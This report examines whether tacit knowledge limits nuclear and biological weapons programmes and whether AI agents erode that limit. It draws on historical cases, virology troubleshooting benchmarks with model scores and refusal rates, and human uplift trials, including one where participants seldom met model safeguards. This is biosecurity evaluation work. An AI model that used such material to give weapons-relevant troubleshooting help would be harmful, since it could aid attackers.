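Every laboratory that passed on the skill of building a laser had a working one of its own. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. A research agent is much like that person, since it may have read everything about a procedure without ever carrying it out. However, two failures in one field are weak evidence, and an agent can compare many people's accounts.

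Collins acknowledged that the example suited the argument unusually well, because the field was so new that few scientists had picked up its skills during their training. A later article on the laser was also far more detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build the laser from that article, but telephoned its authors first and changed its plans as a result.

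A dispute over sapphire shows how small a missing detail can be. For about twenty years, scientists in Moscow reported measurements of sapphire crystals that Western laboratories could not reproduce. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) explains that the Russians hung each crystal from a fine thread, which one of their papers described as having a fatty film. The paper did not mention that one scientist sometimes greased the thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear. Collins (2001) blamed missing tacit knowledge for at least some of the delay in reproducing the measurements. An agent could find the detail today because people have since written about it, but no search could have found it before anyone realised that it mattered.

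### Copying a nuclear weapon with the plans in hand

Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on skills that a country could lose. By early 1943, physicists at Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory, had the basic idea of the bomb and much of the physics, and some expected the rest to be easy. An early plan provided for 43 scientists, assistants and secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered around 3,000. The staff grew partly because the laboratory had taken on extra work in purifying plutonium, but also because the engineering had proved much harder than expected.

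Later programmes could learn from the first one, so they should have been quicker if written knowledge had been enough. The table shows how long several of them took.

| Programme | What it had to work from | Time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Published physics | 1942–1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description from a spy | 1945–1949 |
| Britain | More than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they compiled from memory | 1947–1952 |
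| France | Some scientists who had helped produce nuclear material, but no weapon designers | 1955–1960 |
| China | Soviet training and some documents | about 1955–1964 |
| Iraq | A thorough literature search, computer programs and imported equipment | No weapon by 1991, after starting in the mid-1970s |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American design, but its leader recalled that they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he first asked for 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The British team also meant to make a copy but ended up changing the design. Its members could list the components clearly, but none had worked on every part of the original, and they often didn't know how to make them.

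MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories, without asking for secret information. The designers described judgement they had built up by comparing computer predictions with test results and discussing both with senior colleagues. They said a newcomer took about five years to become useful. One had tried and failed to put this judgement into a classified textbook. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if a country stopped designing weapons for two generations, this knowledge might disappear, and a later team would have to reinvent much of it.

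Each of Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge seems to have been missing in at least one of these cases. The Soviet and British teams lacked practical details that someone could have recorded, which count as relational knowledge. The machinists' skill was somatic, and the designers' shared standards for judging a proposal come closest to collective knowledge.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge limits to this evidence. Their interviewees had a reason to emphasise judgement, because governments were considering a ban on the tests through which designers developed it. However, colleagues who favoured a ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered. Most of the timings include the years spent producing nuclear material, so they don't show how hard the design was. Later teams also knew that the task was possible, so they didn't need to pursue as many alternatives.

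Another of their caveats is that the Los Alamos physicists may have lacked written knowledge from other disciplines, such as metallurgy and engineering, as well as tacit skill. This caveat matters more for research agents, because an agent that reads across disciplines could supply whatever part of the gap was written knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the record points to tacit skill, but call this conclusion tentative because historians had not set out to answer the question.

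An American experiment suggests that people can make substantial progress on a weapon design from written sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no background in nuclear weapons to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They produced a design but did not have to build anything. The national programmes had most of their trouble turning a design into a working weapon.

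### Biological programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes two biological weapons that a Soviet institute designed and other Soviet facilities were meant to produce. The facilities received extensive written procedures and samples, but could not produce either weapon until its original developers came to help. One plant in Kazakhstan took five years to achieve production. Visiting scientists worked beside the staff to fill the gaps in their knowledge, but adapting the procedure to the new site took three more years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original.

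The visitors probably supplied both relational and somatic knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley notes that an experienced scientist may do something essential without being aware of it, and a colleague may pick it up without noticing. But the staff had to experiment to adapt the procedure, because the original developers had never worked at the new site and neither their documents nor their memories could contain the answer.

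Kathleen Vogel, in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, also studied a former production site in Kazakhstan and concluded that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to produce a weapon. The two studies agree, but they may describe the same plant, so they should not count as independent cases.

A team's organisation can also be an obstacle. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley finds that management, the division of work and the social environment held back both large state programmes and smaller efforts, such as those of South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy makes these problems worse because it stops people from sharing what they know. Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that knowledge held by a working group as a whole tends to vanish when the group breaks up.

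The clearest example of missing somatic knowledge comes from open research, in a 2002 experiment that Vogel discusses in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*. American scientists built a virus from commercially available materials, but only after learning to recognise, by sight and other senses, when one preparation was ready. People without this skill failed to repeat the experiment, even with written protocols and free access to materials. Many policymakers nevertheless took the published paper as proof that anyone could now build the virus.

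Harmless student projects run into similar difficulties. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) reviews studies of teams in an international competition to engineer living cells. One student wanted to learn laboratory work as well as computer modelling, but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there wasn't time to learn the basics. Two other teams went through many rounds of failed experiments. Senior scientists usually guide the teams, so these students were not working from papers alone.

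Revill and Jefferson applied Collins's scheme to weapons programmes in 2014, but gave its third kind, collective knowledge, a narrower meaning. Collins uses the term for knowledge that belongs to a whole society, while they use it for what specialists from different fields know when they work together. An agent could supply part of collective knowledge in this narrower sense, because each specialist's textbook knowledge is easy to search, but it could not supply the habits that team members develop by working together.

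Revill and Jefferson also argued that information technology was already eroding some tacit knowledge as people shared more of what they knew, but they still thought tacit knowledge might be an important limit on unskilled people. For example, Nature mentions repeated attempts to make a poison, probably from internet recipes, and most of these attempts did not yield an effective weapon.

### The case against relying on tacit knowledge

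In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the idea of tacit knowledge gives false comfort in safety assessments. RAND, an American research institute, published the final version of the paper in December 2025. Brent and McKelvey treat know-how as tacit only if people cannot easily put it into words, so it stops being tacit once someone explains it. They divide the know-how behind a technical project into "elements of success" and ask which a model can describe. If a model can describe the elements a user needs, they see no reason to presume that a lack of tacit knowledge will stop that user.

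Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no real scientific training but completed difficult chemical work for an attack using information from the internet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a sympathetic summary from the University of Virginia, explains that he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly fix unexpected problems, not just follow instructions. Brent and McKelvey consider this work more complex than the laboratory biology that concerns them.

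They also held conversations with three leading models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance on a biological test case. They recommend new tests that cover every element of success, since existing tests may miss much of the help a model can give. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects language models to substitute for some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire.

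The Norwegian case shows that complex technical work does not always require contact with an expert. The attacker seems to have learned the necessary skills through practice and troubleshooting. But one case can't show whether such attempts succeed one time in three or one in three hundred, because people who try and give up rarely leave a record.

The conversations with models are weaker evidence. In Vogel's example, which involved similar laboratory work, written protocols were not enough for the people who tried to repeat it. Accurate instructions from a model could fail for the same reason. Unlike a protocol, a model can answer questions when something goes wrong, but conversations alone don't show how much this would help someone in the laboratory.

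The closest published criticism comes from Ouagrham-Gormley, who does not name the RAND paper but rejects this definition of tacit knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that it covers only the tips that scientists can easily explain and leaves out unconscious skill and what a team knows collectively. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a novice can't tell whether a model's advice is right, and that even perfect instructions don't give anyone manual skill. Many assessments also cover only the first stage of making a weapon, although later stages require different skills.

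Some of this disagreement is about how to define tacit knowledge. Both sides accept that people can make some of it explicit, and a definition can't settle whether lacking the rest would stop a determined person. The practical question is how many attempts a person needs without a teacher, and whether they can tell from each failure what to change.

Neither side has measured whether AI lowers the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley wants researchers to observe what scientists can do with AI in real experiments, while Brent and McKelvey want better tests of the models. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* leaves open whether AI lowers the barrier or only makes the written parts of the work "look deceptively easy".

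### How far to trust the historical record

These studies cover a handful of programmes, and the same few authors cite one another's cases. Selection could also bias the evidence in either direction. Most of the nuclear programmes in the table succeeded, so the record leaves out groups that gave up early, and including them might make the barriers look higher. The record might also be missing a secret programme that learned quickly from documents, and including it would make the barriers look lower.

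Secrecy limits what researchers can check even about the known cases. For example, the account of Pakistan's programme relies largely on American officials, who said China had supplied a detailed design and that Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it. People who took part in such programmes may also exaggerate how indispensable they were.

A state that wants a reliable arsenal has a harder task than a group that would accept a crude weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody is known to have attempted a deliberately crude nuclear weapon, so the size of past programmes doesn't show the minimum effort needed. Ouagrham-Gormley's work partly answers this point, because the smaller biological programmes she studied ran into the same kinds of organisational trouble.

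Most of these teams also worked before online video, and all of them before AI could answer questions. A reader who got stuck on the laser papers had to telephone or visit someone. Some scientists now film their procedures for publication, which Nature describes as a way to narrow the gap between written and tacit knowledge. Video can show how fast to move or what a finished step looks like, though it can't convey how something feels.

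But technology does not always remove the need for skill. By the 1980s, Iraq could buy equipment that earlier nuclear programmes had to invent, and its scientists had searched the literature thoroughly. International inspectors later examined the programme in unusual detail and found that its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people. Missing know-how does not explain all of the programme's delay, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 disabled a reactor that Iraq may have been counting on. Iraq is still the best historical parallel for a user with a research agent, because it had plenty of explicit knowledge but too few experienced people.

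### What a research agent could change

The table sorts the obstacles in these cases by what an agent could do about them.

| Obstacle | Example | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| A useful detail is public but hard to find | The thread grease, now that people have described it | Find it and explain why it matters |
| The facts are spread across several disciplines | Possibly part of the problem at Los Alamos | Bring them together |
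| Someone is keeping a detail secret | The laser laboratories | Little, unless it leaks or the model can infer it |
| Nobody has recognised that a detail matters | The laser electrodes | Suggest things to test, without knowing the answer |
| Conditions differ at a new site | The plant in Kazakhstan | Suggest causes and changes, which someone still has to try |
| The work needs trained hands or senses | The virus experiment | Describe what to practise and look for |
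| The knowledge belongs to a working group | The nuclear weapon designers | Supply some specialist facts, but not the group's experience |

Agents would help most with the first two obstacles, because repeated searching is good at finding scattered and poorly indexed tips. If the British and American laboratories that found easier ways to make the laser's electrodes had described them on a public forum, an agent might have saved months of work for the group that struggled with the machining. The historical studies therefore probably overstate this part of the barrier for anyone with a good agent today.

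The middle rows depend on troubleshooting. An agent can suggest possible causes for a failure and keep track of which ones the user has ruled out. This could replace some of the telephone calls that the laser builders relied on, but not the visits, during which an expert might spot something that a novice would never think to mention. Photographs and video would help an AI notice such things too, but the user would still have to record the right thing.

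Agents would help least with hands-on skill and teamwork, because people still have to practise and carry out every physical step. An agent might still help a small covert group more than an open one. Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy keeps covert groups from consulting outsiders, and an agent would let them ask questions without recruiting another specialist. Only trials with people, such as a laboratory trial in 2026, can show how much this helps in practice.

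## Written tests of laboratory troubleshooting

Developers estimate a model's practical help in the laboratory mainly from written questions about experiments that went wrong. OpenAI thinks learning laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. It runs four written tests of these skills. Leading models now beat most experts on several of these tests. Most of that advantage seems to come from knowledge in the models' weights, so switching off search would not remove it.

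To write such a question, a scientist recalls a failure, describes it, and records what fixed it. A similar question about bread might show a photograph of a sunken loaf, give the recipe and altitude, and list six statements about the cause and remedy, some true and some false. The baker who wrote it might have learned the answer by ruining several loaves rather than from a book.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

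The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, released with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. The virologists needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had almost six years on average. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover standard methods that could also be misused. SecureBio left out general cell and molecular biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

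Other experts reviewed and edited every question, and the writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. Non-experts then tried the questions with web search, and SecureBio dropped any they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

In the usual format, each question has four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick out every true one. A single mistake loses the mark. Random guessing would get a six-statement question right one time in 64. Even good judgement can score poorly under this rule, since someone who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time, independently, would get fewer than a quarter of six-statement questions right.

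SecureBio compared the models with 36 virologists, who answered only questions in their own declared specialties. They could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, the team's announcement of the results. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the same questions. With six statements to a question, those averages would correspond to judging about 78% and 87% of individual statements correctly, so the gap in underlying knowledge may be smaller than the scores suggest.

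The answer key records what a few virologists agreed was right, and SecureBio found that individual experts were worse than expected at predicting this agreement. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training text contains the views of many specialists, which gives them something like "the wisdom of the crowd". If so, a model could outscore nearly every individual expert while knowing only what some expert already knows. A working virologist can also ask colleagues, which the test did not measure.

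SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which AIs' answers consistently differed from the answer key. If the key is sometimes wrong, even a perfect virologist would score below 100%, by an unknown amount.

### Scores in 2026

| Who took the VCT | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
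| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Anthropic |

Differences of a few points between companies' scores mean little. Anthropic reports the best score from several versions of a model, including one without its safety training. GPT-6 Astra lost points by refusing some questions, and OpenAI calculates that it would have scored 63.1% if every refusal had counted as correct. The number of questions also varies between reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives 350 instead of 322.

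The comparison with people is much clearer. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test, a result SecureBio had previously seen only from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also beat the experts on three related tests that SecureBio has not published. One covers basic molecular biology methods, another covers work on a few especially dangerous human pathogens, and the third, World Class Bio, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol also outscored every expert on all four tests.

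Models sometimes refuse these questions, so a low score can reflect either a lack of knowledge or refusals. On the pathogen test, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 35%, and the pre-release GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%. SecureBio also reports scores for only the questions a model answered, but if a model refuses nearly everything, the few questions left may not be typical.

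### OpenAI's other troubleshooting tests

OpenAI uses the VCT alongside three tests of its own, which differ mainly in where the answers come from.

**Open-ended ProtocolQA** tests whether a model can correct errors in published laboratory protocols. FutureHouse, which also made LitQA2, wrote the original multiple-choice questions by putting serious errors into common protocols and describing the result of following them. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions to require a short written answer, so the model has to propose a correction instead of recognising one. For comparison, 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test.

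The **tacit knowledge and troubleshooting set** has 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, covering five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and has never published them. An outsider could answer some of them only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Others have answers known only to people who have tried the procedure.

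TroubleshootingBench draws on the unpublished experience of scientists with PhDs, who wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. Independent experts reviewed the 156 questions, and 12 other experts took the test.

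The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results from September 2026. The expert figure is roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores, except for the tacit knowledge set, where it is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

| Test | Experts | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
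| Tacit knowledge set | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is an upper limit, because a model would not get every refused question right. On the tacit knowledge set, the two scores imply that Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and refused 16. That would be 38 of the 44 it answered, or 86%, which is above the experts' 80%. OpenAI attributes the large rises in adjusted scores on some tests mostly to more refusals rather than greater ability. The closest earlier result is GPT-5.5 Pro's 81.7%.

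The expert figure for the tacit knowledge set also shows how much pooling knowledge helps. In earlier results from OpenAI, the median expert scored 57%, while the experts' combined answers scored 80%. OpenAI's o1 models all beat the median expert, but none reached 80%. The difference between the two expert scores supports SecureBio's explanation of the VCT results, because combining the experts' answers raised the score by 23 points even though nobody learned anything new.

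OpenAI is considering retiring both the tacit knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench because they may no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Even a score of 48% could be close to the best attainable, because free-text questions about failed experiments can have several defensible answers.

### Whether the knowledge comes from search

Running the same model on the same questions with and without search would help show where its know-how comes from.

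| Without search | With search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | About the same | The know-how is in the weights, or the model can work it out from what is there |
| Low | High | The know-how is on the web, and the model can find and use it |
| Low | Low | The know-how is in neither place, or the model can't use what it finds |

Search could also lower the score if it returned plausible but wrong pages, as it did when researchers removed the supporting documents from BrowseComp questions.

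OpenAI has published comparisons of scores with and without browsing for short factual questions. With browsing, o3 answered 95.4% of the questions on one such test, SimpleQA, correctly, which OpenAI describes as better than its result without browsing. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the VCT or the other three troubleshooting tests. OpenAI lists web search among the tools for one of GPT-6 Astra's protein-design tests, but mentions no tools for the troubleshooting tests. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview search tools for its knowledge tests, which probably included the VCT, and did not report a score without them.

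The evidence still suggests that the models' advantage over experts comes from knowledge in their weights rather than from web search. SecureBio lists web search among the tools for one of its tests of AI agents but lists no tools for its question-and-answer tests, so the models in its own VCT runs probably worked without search. The first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also released in February 2024, a year before OpenAI released its research agent, deep research. The virologists averaged 22.1% even though they could search the web.

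If a model without search beats specialists who have it, the model's advantage can't come from looking things up, and taking away its search tool wouldn't remove that advantage. A model with no web access therefore isn't necessarily safe in this respect. Search helps a lot on BrowseComp, but for troubleshooting advice the model already seems to contain much of the necessary information.

OpenAI's tests offer another clue about whether models succeed by looking up answers. ProtocolQA uses published procedures, so a model with search could find the correct version and compare it with the one in the question. TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished procedures, which a search should not find. If lookup explained the models' success, they should do best against experts on ProtocolQA. But GPT-6 Astra fell short of the top experts on ProtocolQA and beat them on TroubleshootingBench. This is only suggestive,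 because different experts took the two tests and the questions differ in difficulty.

For the same reason, the low ProtocolQA score is not very reassuring. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that someone trying to misuse a published protocol could get the correct version. A research agent could do so in seconds. It would be useful to run ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench with and without search, because search should help much more on ProtocolQA if the unpublished procedures in TroubleshootingBench really are absent from the web.

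A small gain from search on the VCT would be harder to interpret. SecureBio removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching, so results on the remaining questions would understate how often search solves real laboratory problems. Someone whose experiment fails for an ordinary reason may well find the explanation on a supplier's help page. A persistent agent that knows the field's vocabulary might also now find answers that the non-experts missed.

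The know-how in the models' weights came largely from written text, some of it on the public web. SecureBio thinks models have combined fragments from papers, online forums and patents into the equivalent of conversations with hundreds of specialists. Training on all these sources differs from retrieving one page because no single document needs to contain the answer.

Search may undo the effects of data filtering less fully for troubleshooting than for individual facts. In the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models did well because each passage contained the answer to its question. If troubleshooting know-how is spread thinly across thousands of documents, a filtered model might struggle to rebuild it from the few dozen pages it reads during a search. Nobody appears to have tested this, and an agent might get around the problem by finding one very good guide.

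Training on the subject may affect how well a model does. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, an OpenAI model for the life sciences, did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro on tests of virology and biological threats, and OpenAI expected this because it had not specifically trained the model on those subjects. The two models differ in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training data. Some developers filter their data with this kind of knowledge in mind. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's lists of dangerous biological topics informed the design of several leading models. But filtering out the methods in the VCT would make models less useful to legitimate researchers, who use those methods every day.

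Refusal training and classifiers can still block an answer that a model remembers. GPT-6 Astra's 16 refusals on the tacit knowledge set suggest that its training already blocks answers to some of the most sensitive questions.

### How much of this is tacit knowledge

SecureBio describes the VCT as an attempt to measure knowledge that people pick up in laboratory meetings and hallway conversations. That matches Collins's relational tacit knowledge, which someone could write down but hasn't. Writing a question and its answer puts the knowledge into words, so it is no longer tacit for whoever holds the answer key. The test can show that a model knows, or can infer, details that practitioners rarely bother to record. Such details would have helped the British laser builders.

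Written tests can't measure somatic knowledge in the same way, because a correct answer about a delicate step doesn't show that the person asking could perform it. Ho and Berg make the same criticism of multiple-choice tests. They add that virologists don't seem to consider physical skill much more important than the other obstacles, so a high score should still worry someone who thinks tacit knowledge in general is the main barrier. Ouagrham-Gormley gives unconscious skill far more weight, and written test scores can't settle that disagreement.

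The VCT's images complicate the division. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives recognising subtle visual cues as an example of a technical skill that is hard to put into words. People normally learn this skill by looking at many examples with someone more experienced. A model that interprets a photograph correctly can do part of the recognition for the user, even if neither the model nor the user could describe the cue.

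The results may also reflect some collective knowledge. The answer key is based on agreement among virologists, so a model that predicts it well has apparently learned some of that community's standards from its writing, which Collins's account would not lead one to expect. But agreement about a described experiment is a small part of what a working group knows, and the test involves no work with other people.

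The experts who write the questions also do some of the user's work in advance by deciding which details matter, describing them in the right terms and leaving out most of the rest. A novice may not notice the detail that explains the failure, or may not realise that anything has failed. SecureBio acknowledges that asking such a precise question takes expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck. That is plausible where the missing background is written down, but less convincing where the beginner has to notice what has gone wrong at the bench. A model can help with this by asking the user questions, but a test with fixed wording does not allow it to.

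Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than WMDP or ProtocolQA because its questions are harder and test practical know-how. They take a poor score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they find a high score ambiguous because real work is more complicated than any question and also requires equipment and premises. Mueller and Donoughe likewise say it is an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk. With an AI's help, novices can beat experts on some written biology tests, but in a laboratory they also have to carry out the advice.

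They would also have to cope with bad advice. GPT-6 Astra would have got more than a third of the questions on TroubleshootingBench wrong even if every refusal had counted as a correct answer.

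## Trials comparing people with AI and people with only the internet

Written tests measure how good a model's advice is, but a user still has to ask for that advice, judge it and act on it. Uplift trials include the user. Researchers give people a task, let some use AI and the rest only the web, and compare the results. AI has made novices several times more successful on written tasks, but in the largest public laboratory trial, about the same small share of people finished the work with and without it.

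The earliest controlled trials found little effect, even on written tasks. In 2024, RAND had teams plan a biological attack with or without 2023 language models and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students, and the gains were too small to rule out chance.

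### Novices with a choice of models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, where "in silico" means on a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. People in the control condition could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries in the search results. The others could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other leading models of mid-2025, and could compare the models' answers. They could also use a research agent, Gemini Deep Research, once an hour.

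Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold increase (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Novices with AI got roughly three and a half times as many answers right as those without it, but still got more than four in five wrong.

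The effect varied a great deal between tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Test on dangerous human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long design task, with the key paper provided | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The VCT result probably overstates how much AI would help with ordinary problems, because the test leaves out questions that non-experts could answer by searching.

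For the task in the last row, everyone received the scientific paper it was based on, and the advantage from using AI disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If they are right, much of AI's help on such problems comes from finding the right source, which is what a research agent does. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models refused some requests, so the cause is uncertain.

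The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the VCT, for example, they beat the virologists' average of about 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of basic molecular biology methods, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices using models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Leaked answers may have contributed to the novices' lead, because a few participants had found that test's questions online, which led the researchers to stop using it early.

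Participants seem to have lost marks by overriding good advice from the models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Even when participants were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

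The study's narrow confidence interval may make its sample look stronger than it is. The written results come from many answers by only ten people, who had no scientific background and switched between using AI and not using it from one task to the next over two months. The other 47 participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long computing task, either with AI or without it. Switching cancels out differences in ability, but the ten could have used what they learned from AI in tasks they did without it, which would make the measured uplift too small.

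Other features could have inflated the measured benefit of AI. Participants knew when they had AI, and may have tried harder or expected to do better. Some had experience in evaluating models and writing prompts, so they may have used AI more skilfully than most novices would. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. They had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to keep searching when they couldn't find an answer online.

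Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting information despite the models' safeguards. They based this on an automated analysis that found no sign of difficulty in what those participants wrote. Participants who never mentioned a refusal may not have met one, or may not have thought it worth recording. The result is good evidence that safeguards seldom stopped people from working on the study's questions. It is weaker evidence about requests for more dangerous help, because many of the questions concern methods that legitimate researchers use every day.

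Anthropic runs its own trials before releasing models. In 2025, its trials found that AI notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Earlier trials such as these sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs instead of novices. The biologists wrote better plans with the model than with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

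### Four hazardous fields in one trial

Nearly all uplift trials concern biology, so they can't test whether AI weakens safeguards in every field at once. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a trial across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans for invented scenarios. Experts rated the plans without knowing which involved AI. In three of the fields, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject.

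Each field had three groups. One planned with an ordinary search engine, and another with the AI model from the start. The third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. This design separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. To count as "material uplift", the model had to raise the same rating in both comparisons by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of the rating scale.

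| Field | AI-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

Raters judged the instruction to be expert-level equally often in the chemical and radiological plans, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. A model can give expert-level instruction without adding much to what people achieve with a search engine. Without the search-engine groups, the chemical and radiological results would have looked equally worrying.

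In at least one field, access to the model also had significant and opposite effects on the ratings when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. A trial that measured only one of these tasks could have reached the wrong conclusion about the model as a whole.

This is the best direct evidence that uplift differs between fields, but it doesn't show that there was no uplift in three of them, because each group had only 35 to 49 people and the criterion was strict enough to miss smaller gains. In the chemical field, for instance, the model did improve some non-scientific parts of revised plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are experts' predictions about what would work.

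The trial tested one unnamed model before its release. Amazon then trained the model further to avoid the kinds of help that had caused concern and updated its content moderation system. In a repeat of the trial, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps people do the physical work. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

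Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The internet group could use search engines, videos and scientific papers, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

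Participants necessarily knew which group they were in, but the people assessing their work did not. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before passing them on. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success in advance, so they couldn't pick a more flattering one later. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before they knew which results belonged to which group.

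There were five tasks, and participants could try each as often as they liked. Three were "core" tasks that together represent a longer virology procedure, using low-risk materials. The table combines the trial's main result with the rates for individual tasks in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
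| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Designing and assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a low-risk virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold.

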